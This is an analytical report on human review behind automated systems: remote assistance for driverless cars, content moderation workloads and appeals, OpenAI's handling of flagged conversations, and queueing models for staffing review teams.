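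In November 2023, shortly after California suspended its driverless permits, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, told CNBC that a remote session began about every four to five miles and that its cars were in a session 2% to 4% of the time. At one session every four to five miles, each of Waymo's agents would get 68 to 85 requests an hour, or one every 42 to 53 seconds. Waymo's rate may be very different, and McNamara wrote that it was falling. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

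Waymo's staffing figures are probably out of date. The company served six cities in February, and by August it was sending cars to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of its agents.

### Seven companies compared

None of the seven companies told Markey how often agents help. Their answers to his other questions differ widely. The table draws on their letters and on figures they later gave his office. The delays are the time taken to send information one way between car and agent.

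| Company | Where agents work | Most direct action described | One-way delay in milliseconds | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Give advice | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100–140, at worst 500 | Just under 7 hours, without breaks |
| Motional | Nevada | Suggest or approve a path | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Not given |
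| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | 200 | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours, without breaks |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Suggest a path; prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | 150 from US sites, 250 from abroad | Typically 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path | At worst 333 | Not given |

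Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets agents drive a car directly. It describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The car must be stationary when the agent takes over, and the agent can go faster than 2 mph only if the car's software allows it.

Waymo is the only one of these companies with remote assistance agents outside the US. Its agents in the Philippines need a local driver's licence and training in American road rules, but not a US licence. The other companies require a US licence, although Motional makes exceptions for a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

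Markey's office considers the delays a serious safety risk and points out that Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer when the agent is abroad. McNamara replied that the route through the network matters more than distance, since Waymo's two American sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. For remote assistance, neither delay seems long enough to matter much. At 25 mph, a car travels less than three metres in 250 milliseconds. If an agent takes five seconds to understand the scene and answer, the car travels 56 metres in that time. Advice can therefore be out of date when it arrives, wherever the agent is, so the car has to check it against what is on the road at that moment.

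The report by Markey's office cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues to show that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That finding is relevant to Tesla, which did not disclose its delay. It does not apply to agents who only answer questions, and the report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

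### Hours, fatigue and mistakes

The 2019 paper is about delay and does not measure how tiring or demanding an agent's job is. An agent joins a scene already under way, has seconds to understand it, and then moves on to another car, perhaps in a different city. In their letters, the companies describe how they try to keep agents alert. These are the companies' own accounts, and none includes how many requests an agent handles in an hour, how often agents give wrong answers or how many agents report fatigue.

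Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. They have to leave their desks during breaks, and company policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reports being tired. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, and a lunch break. Before each shift, its agents answer a questionnaire about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses them. Tesla gives two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, and limits agents to five days in a row.

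Waymo's agents can log out when they are tired, and the software passes their work to others. The company has a wellness programme that assesses mental health and "cognitive overload", but McNamara's letter includes no results from it. One typical shift runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m.

Waymo judges agents on correctness and speed. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before taking live requests again. This removes potentially unsafe agents, but it also pushes agents to be both quick and cautious, which can conflict when a scene is unclear. May Mobility instead turns a poorly handled session into a training simulation and counsels the agent. It dismisses people only for severe or repeated problems. The letters contain no evidence on which approach leads to fewer errors.

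### Rules on remote staff

No federal standards governed remote assistance when Markey's office published its report in March 2026. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and said he was working on a bill. Politicians in both parties have raised concerns about overseas agents. In February, the Republican congressman Buddy Carter cited Peña's testimony about the Philippines in a letter asking the transport secretary to investigate them (Carter (2026)). A separate federal bill would require remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless trucks to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026).

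California went further on 28 April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles updated its rules for driverless vehicles. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation (2026) called the update the most significant revision since 2018. The new rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

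In September California's governor signed a further law, SB 1246, which takes effect on 1 July 2028. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires manufacturers to have enough remote drivers or assistants to respond immediately to every request for support. The only exception is for mobile network failures outside the manufacturer's control. Manufacturers must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they expect. State law already requires a person to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

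Earlier drafts of California Senate Bill 1246 would have fixed a ratio of remote workers to vehicles. An analysis by the California Legislature describes one worker for every five passenger vehicles, and a later version required one for every three. Under the stricter ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty, even if the cars rarely sent requests. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised the ratio as arbitrary and objected that the bill treated assistants and drivers alike. The official summary of the signed law mentions no ratio. A duty to respond immediately addresses safety more directly, but regulators will need data on response times to enforce it.

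The summary also says that remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, but it does not mention remote assistants in that requirement. The dispute between Koopman and Waymo could therefore affect whether Waymo can keep using staff in the Philippines for cars in California. It probably can if they are assistants, but not if a regulator or court decides that they are drivers. The law's preamble makes this less certain, because it says that people "providing remote input" to vehicles must also be in the country.

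## How a content decision passes through human review

A decision about a post can pass through several people over weeks or months, whereas a remote agent helping a driverless car usually decides in seconds. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a knife held to a person's neck, with no visible wound, which one person would call a violation and another would not. For each of 14 of the 24 disturbing images in the pilot tests, over 93% of people agreed that the image broke rules modelled on Facebook's. For the other ten, the figure ranged from about 35% to 89%.

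### From the report to the first decision

A photograph enters the review queue when a classifier gives it a middling score for violence or a user reports it. A moderator then sees the picture, the accompanying text and whatever context the platform's software provides. Facebook's moderators can blur a picture or turn it grey to make it less upsetting, though some find that these tools make accurate work harder.

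The moderator first decides whether a post breaks the rules and, if it does, then picks the rule it breaks. Facebook claims this procedure gives the most accurate decisions. Lewitzka and colleagues built it into a simulation of the job, and the moderators they surveyed from several platforms tended to agree that it matched their work. The simulation has seven rules, covering dead bodies outside medical settings, self-injury, hate speech, harm to animals, harm to property, torture and violent death.

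The knife photograph does not clearly break any of these rules. Nobody in it is dead or injured, and it may be a still from a film. The rule against torture comes closest, but the moderator would have to guess what happened next. A moderator who keeps to the wording answers "no", and the photograph stays up. A caption such as "you're next" could bring it under a rule against threats, if the platform has one. If the picture might show a real hostage, the moderator may have instructions to escalate it to a specialist.

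### Why the rules leave little room for judgement

Frontline moderators mostly have no discretion to judge a post by what the poster meant, according to *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an AI model that labels posts by reading a written policy. The paper describes frontline rules as "black and white codes", which policy teams write so that the result depends as little as possible on who applies them.

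The main reason is consistency. A large platform may have thousands of moderators. If each judged the knife photograph by its probable meaning, copies of it would stay up or come down depending on who reviewed them. Under a rule that requires a visible wound, nearly all moderators reach the same decision, even when it is a bad one. Consistent decisions also make better training data, because a classifier cannot learn a clear rule from inconsistent ones.

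Specialists can consider what a rule is for and what the platform wants to achieve, but they work too slowly to do this for more than a tiny fraction of posts. The frontline rules therefore have to cover as many edge cases as possible in advance, so they keep getting longer. Each exception makes the policy fairer in principle but gives moderators another judgment they can get wrong. For example, a rule about a slur is easy to apply if only the word matters, but becomes much harder if people may use the word about themselves, as Meta allows, because the moderator then has to work out who is speaking.

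*CoPE* has two lead authors who work at Zentropi, the company that developed the model, so they have an interest in presenting human review as rigid. But a platform that let thousands of reviewers use their own judgement would struggle to explain its decisions to users, whatever software it used.

### Speed and accuracy targets

Lewitzka and colleagues put a moderator's daily workload at about 700 to 2,000 items, while Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, cite 600 to 800. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, write that moderators often have to make decisions in about 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. All three papers take their figures from earlier research, so the figures may not describe current conditions. An eight-hour shift without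 breaks would allow about 41 seconds per item for 700 items, or 14 seconds for 2,000.

Employers also check accuracy. In 2019 Casey Newton described the system at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, where each moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week. A second employee checked 50 or 60 of them, and the target was 95% accuracy, which in practice meant agreement with the checker. Such a small sample also makes the score unreliable. If the checker looked at 50 decisions a week, a moderator who is right 95% of the time would miss the target by chance in about 46% of weeks.

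The two targets conflict because hard posts take much longer than easy ones. Suppose a moderator has to review 1,000 posts in eight hours, or one every 29 seconds. If 900 are easy and take 20 seconds each, they take five hours, which leaves 108 seconds for each of the other 100. Spending five minutes on each hard post would alone take more than eight hours.

A moderator who is short of time can rush the easy posts, guess on the hard ones, or escalate them to a smaller, slower team. Accuracy scores also encourage moderators to choose the answer the checker is likely to give. For the knife photograph, following the rule's literal wording is the quickest choice and the one a checker is most likely to accept, even if the moderator suspects a real threat.

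### Hate speech on Twitter and the cost of reviewing more of it

Many posts that break a platform's rules are never removed. Tonneau and colleagues measured this on Twitter, now X, using all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 24 hours in September 2022. Native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets, with three people judging each one against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 new hateful tweets a day.

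Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. This figure overstates what Twitter removed because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves, which the researchers could not tell apart from Twitter's removals. Account suspensions, which only the platform can impose, accounted for 8.6%. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between tweets and accounts, hateful tweets were at most about three percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary ones. By contrast, about half of the tweets with adult content and 56% of the scams were gone. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, although the sample had too few of them to detect a small difference.

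Elon Musk bought Twitter during those five months, in October 2022. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the result to the previous team, which stayed in place for about a month. This attribution is reasonable for explicit threats, because a working system should remove them within days, but the five-month figure cannot fully separate the old management's results from the new management's.

The researchers then simulated how much exposure to hate a given number of moderators could prevent. Software ranks the tweets using a score for hatefulness and the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes, so moderators start with hateful-looking tweets that are spreading. Each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. Three moderators review each tweet that is checked, so the team gets through about 267 different tweets a day per moderator. The researchers assumed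 that moderators recognize every hateful tweet they review.

With the number of moderators X reported in 2023, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure across six languages. The table shows what reaching 80% would require, with costs given as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderator positions, all eight languages | Cost for English | Cost for all eight languages |
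|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 8.2% | 16.6% |

Preventing exposure to hateful tweets takes less work than reviewing most of them, because most reach few people. Two-thirds got no response in their first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% received 80% of the engagement.

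With the reported staff, review would have prevented a meaningful share of exposure in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. The software was better at ranking hate in Spanish and Portuguese than in English, so the more likely cause in those two languages is a shortage of moderators. Arabic had both weak ranking and too few moderators. German reached a high level of protection with roughly 1,000 moderators, while Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many. The wages used in the study imply that English, the platform's largest language, would need only about 1,100 of the 21,665 positions.

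These costs are rough estimates that include wages but not managers, training or equipment, and real moderators make mistakes. The simulation also uses engagement in the first ten minutes as a substitute for later exposure, although the software needs those ten minutes to rank the tweets. Costs could be lower, however, because platforms often use one reviewer per post instead of three, and better detection software would reduce the number of tweets people have to read.

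Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a large reduction is affordable because its cost for English, 1.3% of revenue, is far below the maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act, 10% of global turnover. The figures support the claim that Twitter could have paid for it, but they are weaker evidence that the fines give a platform enough reason to pay. Spending 1.3% of revenue every year to avoid a 10% fine saves money only if the yearly chance of the full fine is above 13%. The researchers also note that regulators have been slow to enforce such rules.

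### Appeals

The person who posted the knife photograph can ask the platform to reconsider if it is removed, and the person who reported it can do so if it stays up. In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to handle these complaints. The text, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to reverse a wrong decision without undue delay, give reasons for its answer and tell the user what other means of redress are available.

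Article 20 also requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that staff could supervise the process without examining every complaint. The law therefore provides for a second review on appeal but may not guarantee that a person looks at the post. Article 20 does not require a person to make the first decision either. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not comply with the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

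Over the first two years of the Digital Services Act, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, according to a blog post that adds up the platforms' own reports, *DSA appeals do they work*.

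A user who loses an appeal to the platform can go to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, checks whether the platform followed its own policies. It takes 65 days on average, and platforms do not have to obey its decisions. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for posts that platforms had removed, 63% for posts they had left up, and 70% for reported hate speech they had left up.

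Overturn rates of 30% or 59% don't measure how often platforms make wrong decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. TikTok (2025) put the accuracy of its moderation at 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Suppose a platform removes a million posts with that accuracy, so 8,000 removals are wrong. If half of the people affected by wrong removals appeal, and 1% of everyone else does, the platform receives 13,920 appeals and should uphold 4,000 of them. Its overturn rate would be 29%, although only 0.8% of its removals were wrong.

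By the same arithmetic, a high overturn rate is compatible with TikTok's figure but does not confirm it, because many people with a good case never appeal and the second reviewer can be wrong too. The rate can also change with who appeals, even if the quality of moderation stays the same.

Default decisions can distort overturn rates even more. When a platform does not send Appeals Centre Europe the disputed content within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default. It did so in 72% of all its decisions, mostly about suspended accounts. Counting these as overturned would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, although nobody had reviewed the content. The reviewed cases still show that disputed first decisions are unreliable, because the centre, an independent reviewer, overturned more than half of them under the platform's own rules.

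### Flagged conversations with chatbots

Companies that run chatbots review conversations in a similar way. Nobody else sees a private conversation, so a case usually starts with an automated flag rather than a complaint. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT conversations that may involve violence. Classifiers, other AI models and lists of prohibited material flag a conversation or an account. A trained reviewer then looks at the flagged exchange, the rest of the conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour.

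The reviewer can dismiss the case, escalate it, or find a violation that leads to a ban. In the most serious cases, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. A user can appeal a ban, but nobody can appeal a decision not to call the police, because the people in danger do not know about it.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account that its software had flagged and its reviewers had examined. The account belonged to an 18-year-old who, according to the authorities, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, most of them at a school. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered telling the police about the account but decided against it (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, wrote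 to a Canadian minister that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold (O'Leary, 2026). The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that people present at the school filed on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended contacting the police, but Chris Lehane's public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, the executive in charge of the investigators, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part.

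One of the complaints makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without direct knowledge. The allegation therefore needs support from internal records or testimony. British Columbia has since filed its own lawsuit over the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

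Both sides accept that the software flagged the account and people reviewed it eight months before the shooting. The failure came at the last escalation, from the company to the police. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today.

Looser criteria should catch more people who are planning violence, but they will also send the police more private conversations from people who would never have hurt anyone. It is not known what proportion of the users who meet the new criteria would go on to attack somebody. To judge where the threshold should be, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI refers and what the police find. Neither O'Leary's letter nor the company's description of its process includes this information.

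## What happens when more cases arrive than reviewers can handle

Looser criteria for police referrals give OpenAI's investigators more conversations to assess, just as a lower threshold on a filter gives moderators more posts. Whether the staff can keep up depends on the average number of new cases per minute (the arrival rate, λ) and the average number that one reviewer finishes per minute of work (the service rate, μ). A team of k reviewers can finish kμ cases a minute, so its utilisation is ρ = λ/(kμ).

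Waits settle around a finite average only if utilisation is below 1. Above 1, the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. Even at exactly 1, the backlog tends to grow, because reviewers sit idle when cases happen to arrive slowly and cannot recover that time later.

### Waiting times near full capacity

The standard model of a team of reviewers who share one queue is called M/M/k. It assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, that review times also vary at random, and that a free reviewer takes the case that has waited longest. The mean wait is the probability that all reviewers are busy when a case arrives, divided by the team's spare capacity, kμ − λ, where k is the number of reviewers, μ is the average number of cases each can review per minute, and λ is the average number that arrive per minute. If ten reviewers average one minute per case and 8 cases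 arrive per minute, 41% of cases have to wait and the team has room for two more a minute, so the mean wait is 0.41/2 minutes, or about 12 seconds.

| Arrivals per minute | Utilisation | Share of cases that wait | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 41% | 12 seconds | 1.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 67% | 40 seconds | 6 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 83% | 99 seconds | 16 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 96% | 9.6 minutes | 95 |
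| 12 | 120% | Nearly all | Keeps rising | Grows by 2 a minute |

An increase from 8 to 9.5 arrivals a minute adds 19% to the work and makes the wait eight times as long. At 8 a minute, reviewers are idle for a fifth of their shift, and that slack keeps the wait at 12 seconds. A manager who sees the idle time may wrongly conclude that the team is too big.

An overload also causes delays after it ends. If a team can review 10 cases a minute and 12 arrive each minute for an hour, about 120 are waiting at the end of the hour. When arrivals fall back to 8 a minute, the team can reduce the backlog by only two cases a minute, so it needs another hour to catch up.

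Splitting a team makes waits longer even if nobody works more slowly, because some reviewers sit idle while cases pile up for others. When 8 cases a minute are shared equally, two separate teams of five have a mean wait of 33 seconds, and ten reviewers with a queue each have a mean wait of four minutes. Platforms have to split their moderators by language, and Waymo sends some tasks only to agents with the right certificate, so the total headcount overstates how many people are available for any one kind of case.

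### Why edge cases arrive together

The figures above assume that cases arrive independently, but edge cases often don't. The cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one car can't handle an event, any other car that encounters it probably can't either. A new slang term can put thousands of posts into a filter's uncertain range on the same day.

Suppose the ten reviewers still get an average of 8 cases a minute, but in groups of 40 every five minutes, and each case takes exactly one minute. The team starts ten immediately, and the other 30 wait one, two or three minutes. The mean wait is 90 seconds instead of 12, although utilisation is still 80%.

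Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how many agents a remote support centre needs when requests come in batches. In the design they studied, a car that foresees trouble sends one request, and software turns it into many simulated versions of what might happen next. Each version goes to a different agent, so that the car has an answer ready for whichever one occurs. The system is stable only if the number of batches per minute times the average batch size is below the team's combined service rate.

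Meeting that condition does not guarantee short waits. Suppose ten batches of 20 requests arrive in an average minute and each request takes a minute, which keeps 200 agents busy on average. If the same 200 requests arrived independently, about 244 agents would keep the chance that all are busy near 1 in 1,000. With batches, the approximation from Daw and colleagues gives about 342. They warn that a centre that treats batches as merely a higher arrival rate will always be understaffed.

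The number of agents needed grows in direct proportion to batch size, but more slowly than the rate at which batches arrive. In estimates for American cities, Los Angeles had 2.1 times as much traffic as Minneapolis and needed 1.8 times as many agents. Doubling the batch size doubled the number of agents needed in every city.

This suggests that a robotaxi company's staffing needs depend on how its fleet grows as well as on the fleet's size. A company that doubles its fleet by entering new cities gets twice as many requests, but they stay mostly independent, so it needs less than twice the staff. If it doubles the fleet in one city instead, a single event can leave twice as many cars needing help at once, and answering them all promptly would take about twice as many agents. Extending the result from batches sent by one car to requests from many cars is an inference, but Daw and colleagues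 list bursts across vehicles as another source of batches and expect requests in very quick succession to act much like a batch.

Their staffing totals are much less useful than these rules. They concluded that a fleet of 1,000 taxis would need no more agents than cars, even with batches of 500. The calculation used 2018 test reports, in which Cruise's cars needed a human driver to take over once every 5,205 miles. In 2023, Cruise's cars had a remote session every four to five miles, about a thousand times as often.

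### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits at the junction until someone answers. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to reply. Some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo had been returning cars to the depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities.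 At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park or recall cars. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still off.

The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to move the car in the other stops, of which there were at most 63. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved. Senator Cortese's office gave a figure of about 1,500 stalled cars, but this is probably a count of stops, since the 829 cars stopped about twice each on average.

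Waymo cautions that the dark signals did not cause all the stops, since the total can include cars held up by erratic drivers, heavy traffic or a blocked merge. The caveat is reasonable, because the Commission's measure counts any long stop in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, and Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether help was necessary. But Waymo did not break the stops down by cause, or report how many requests came in and how long agents took to answer them. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the disruption came from cars waiting for an agent.

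The order of events suggests that overload was a large part of the problem. The same software had handled dark signals all afternoon, and the trouble began when requests surged, though nightfall and evening traffic came at about the same time. The remote staff's limited capacity also makes overload plausible. Waymo had 70 agents on duty in February 2026, and if each answer takes 15 seconds, that many agents can handle 280 requests a minute. If all 829 cars had been on the road together and each had sent one request every three minutes, they would have used nearly all of that capacity, leaving almost none for other cities.

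Waymo made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner. In the ten-reviewer example, 55 minutes of overload leaves 110 cases waiting, while stopping it after ten minutes leaves 20. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more context and reduces the number of questions. The second change probably helps more because it lowers the arrival rate: staff answer once a question that hundreds of cars would otherwise send. But a mistake in marking the region could affect every car inside it. Both changes are specific to dead traffic signals, and cars would send different questions during a flood or an earthquake.

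### Which case to review first

Once a backlog exists, the order of review affects how much harm the waiting does. Under the c-mu rule, a classic way to set that order, reviewers take the case with the highest c × μ, where c is the harm done by each minute the case waits and μ is the rate at which a reviewer can finish cases of that kind.

Suppose one harmful post gets 6 views a minute and takes two minutes to review, while another gets 4 views a minute and takes one. Multiplying views per minute by reviews per minute gives 6 × 0.5 = 3 for the first post and 4 × 1 = 4 for the second, so the second is reviewed first even though fewer people are seeing it. In that order, the posts get a total of 22 views before their reviews are finished, compared with 24 in the other order.

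The rule works well when the penalty for delay (the holding cost) is known in advance, but it rarely is for a post whose audience is still growing. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small example. One text post and one video arrive in every period, and reviewers can check only one post per period. An unreviewed text post incurs a penalty of 2 per period for five periods. An unreviewed video incurs 3 in its first period, then has an equal chance of incurring nothing more or going viral and incurring 6 in each of the next four.

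The c-mu rule picks each new video over a text post, because the video scores 3 and the text post scores 2. Ranking posts by expected total cost gives the same order, since a video averages 15 and a text post 10. Reviewers then never reach the text posts, so every text post incurs its full cost of 10. Waiting one period to see whether a new video goes viral works better. The reviewer then takes the video if it has gone viral, and otherwise takes a text post, because the video no longer needs review. This reduces the average cost per period from 10 to 8.

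Gocmen and colleagues propose giving every waiting post an index. The simplified version multiplies the probability that the post breaks the rules by the sum of its recent views and its predicted future views, with a cap on the prediction. The cap keeps a small chance of enormous popularity from pushing a post to the front too early. If the post does become popular, its recent views will raise its index, and a reviewer can still deal with it then.

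One study compared a new index for ranking posts in the review queue with three simpler ones. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability of a violation alone, and Meta by that probability times recent views. The third index, from a published simulator of Meta's system, uses predicted future views without a cap. The test used the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos and assumed that reviewers could see between 1% and 20% of the queue. The new index reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6%. With it, reviewers could prevent as many of those views as under the better of the existing rules while working 11% to 20% fewer hours.

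The test was a simulation and did not use any platform's real queue. The researchers assigned each video's probability of a violation at random, so the simulation leaves out any link between whether a video breaks the rules and how widely it spreads. The gain persisted in simulated user posts and, though smaller, in simulated advertisements. Two of the four authors work at Meta, which also sponsored the research.

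In all these simulations the team is permanently overloaded. Old posts lose their audience and drop out unreviewed, which keeps the queue from growing forever. Ranking therefore determines which posts get reviewed, as well as how long they wait. If the ranking uses views to measure harm, a threat that only its target reads would rank far below a crude joke with 10,000 views, even though the threat may do more damage. A platform that ranks this way needs a separate route for severe harm to one person.

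### Admitting fewer cases

Another remedy is to send fewer cases to review when the queue is long. The earlier calculation of which posts to review gave each review a penalty of 0.5 and sent posts with a 5% to 75% chance of being harmful to a moderator. If a long queue raises the penalty to 1.5, because each new case delays all the others, the range shrinks to 15% to 25%. Thresholds that stay fixed all day therefore send moderators too many posts at busy times, too few at quiet times, or both.

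Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, prove that a fixed threshold for sending posts to human review can perform very badly. In their example, one post arrives in each period, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a post in that time. All posts look alike to the software, so a fixed threshold sends either all of them for review or none. Sending none leaves the reviewer idle, while sending all of them makes the queue grow until most posts have lost their audience before the reviewer reaches them.

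When a post arrives, their rule takes the loss the platform should expect over the post's lifetime if nobody reviews it, and multiplies that by a scaling factor. The post joins the queue only if the result is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. Suppose an unreviewed post has an expected loss of 0.4 an hour, people will keep seeing it for 100 hours, and the scaling factor is 0.1. The result is 0.4 × 100 × 0.1 = 4, so the post joins the queue if four or fewer similar posts are waiting. A post with a tenth of the expected loss joins only if none are waiting.

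The avoidable loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation under the fixed rules, but at most with the square root of that time under the rule that depends on the queue. If posts circulate for 100 times as long, the worst case under the queue-dependent rule is about 10 times as bad, instead of 100 times. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right, which makes admitting posts for review look more valuable than it is.

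Turning cases away also gives the software fewer corrected examples to learn from. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform with many borderline text posts and a new kind of video, 95% of which is harmful. The queue of text posts is always longer, so reviewers stay on it and never get to a video. The software has no labels for videos and leaves them all up. They propose reserving one priority place in the queue for a post whose label the software would learn something from. This takes little of the reviewers' time and serves much the same purpose as the random audits described earlier.

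### What happens to a case while it waits

Every queue needs a default action, which applies until a reviewer decides and becomes final if nobody does. A good default reduces the harm a long queue causes, but it doesn't shorten the queue. In Lykouris and Weng's system, the software keeps or removes each post on arrival, choosing the option with the lower expected loss, and a reviewer can reverse that later. With the losses used earlier, a post with a 10% chance of being harmful would stay up while it waits, and one with a 60% chance would come down.

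A car's usual default is to stop or stay where it is. One car can safely wait at a dark junction for a few seconds, but dozens of waiting cars can block the streets and hold up fire engines. The San Francisco outage showed that a default that is safe for one machine can cause trouble when many use it at once. Companies therefore need to test defaults with the whole local fleet waiting and no agent answering for a long time.

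If the car proceeded by default after a time limit, it would clear the junction, but it would sometimes drive on when it should not. Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway when they get no answer. This avoids both problems, but it requires somewhere to pull over, which city centres often lack.

### How a long queue changes the review itself

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers work the same way however many cases are waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) drops that assumption. It models a team that checks AI-written drafts, such as a recommended decision on a post. A reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it.

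Time spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so the best policy is to check only drafts whose risk is above θ/(κK), where θ is the value of a unit of reviewer time, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ and therefore the threshold, so more drafts go through unchecked and reviewers spend less time on each of the others.

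In one modeled example, drafts arrive at the same rate in two settings, but risky ones are more common in the second. The extra checking makes the team busier, so the risk of error at which a draft gets checked rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% risk would be checked in the first setting but not in the second. Scrutiny falls when more drafts need it, even though the reviewers in the model are neither tired nor careless and make the best use of their limited time.

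When review times vary, the mean wait for a single team is λE[S²]/(2(1 − ρ)), where λ is the rate at which cases arrive, ρ is the fraction of time the team is busy, and E[S²] is the average of the squared time per case. A ten-hour case adds 100 times as much to this average as a one-hour case, so a tool that makes most cases quicker but a few much longer can lengthen the queue.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare a team that needs about an hour per task with one that spends half an hour checking an AI draft. In 15% of the AI-assisted tasks, an error gets through and causes extra work that takes 2.3 hours on average. The mean time per task still falls from 1 hour to 0.85, but the time varies more from task to task. When 0.5 tasks arrive an hour, this variation raises the mean wait before anyone starts on a task from 33 to 42 minutes. AI drafting shortens the wait only above about 0.76 arrivals an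 hour, when the manual team is so near its limit that the saving in average time matters more than the added variation. At 0.9 arrivals an hour, the mean wait is 5 hours without AI and 3.1 with it.

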